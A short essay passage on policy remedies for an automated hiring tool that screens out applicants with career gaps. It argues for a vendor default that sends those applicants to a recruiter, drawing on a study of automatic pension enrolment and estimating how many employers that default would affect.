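A default setting does not depend on anyone reading the notice. The vendor could set the tool so that whenever it leaves out an applicant with a career gap, it sends that applicant to a recruiter, unless the employer turns this off. Defaults can have large effects. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a company that began to enrol new employees in its pension plan automatically. Participation was 86%, compared with 49% among similar employees who had had to sign up themselves.

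Staying in a pension plan takes no effort, however, while the hiring default would give a recruiter about 280 more résumés to read each year. Suppose 70% of employers kept the setting and recruiters at half of those read the résumés. The warning would then change hiring at 35% of employers, slightly more than the other three remedies achieve together. The regulator could ask the vendor how many customers had turned the setting off, but it would need the employers' records to find out whether anyone had read the résumés.
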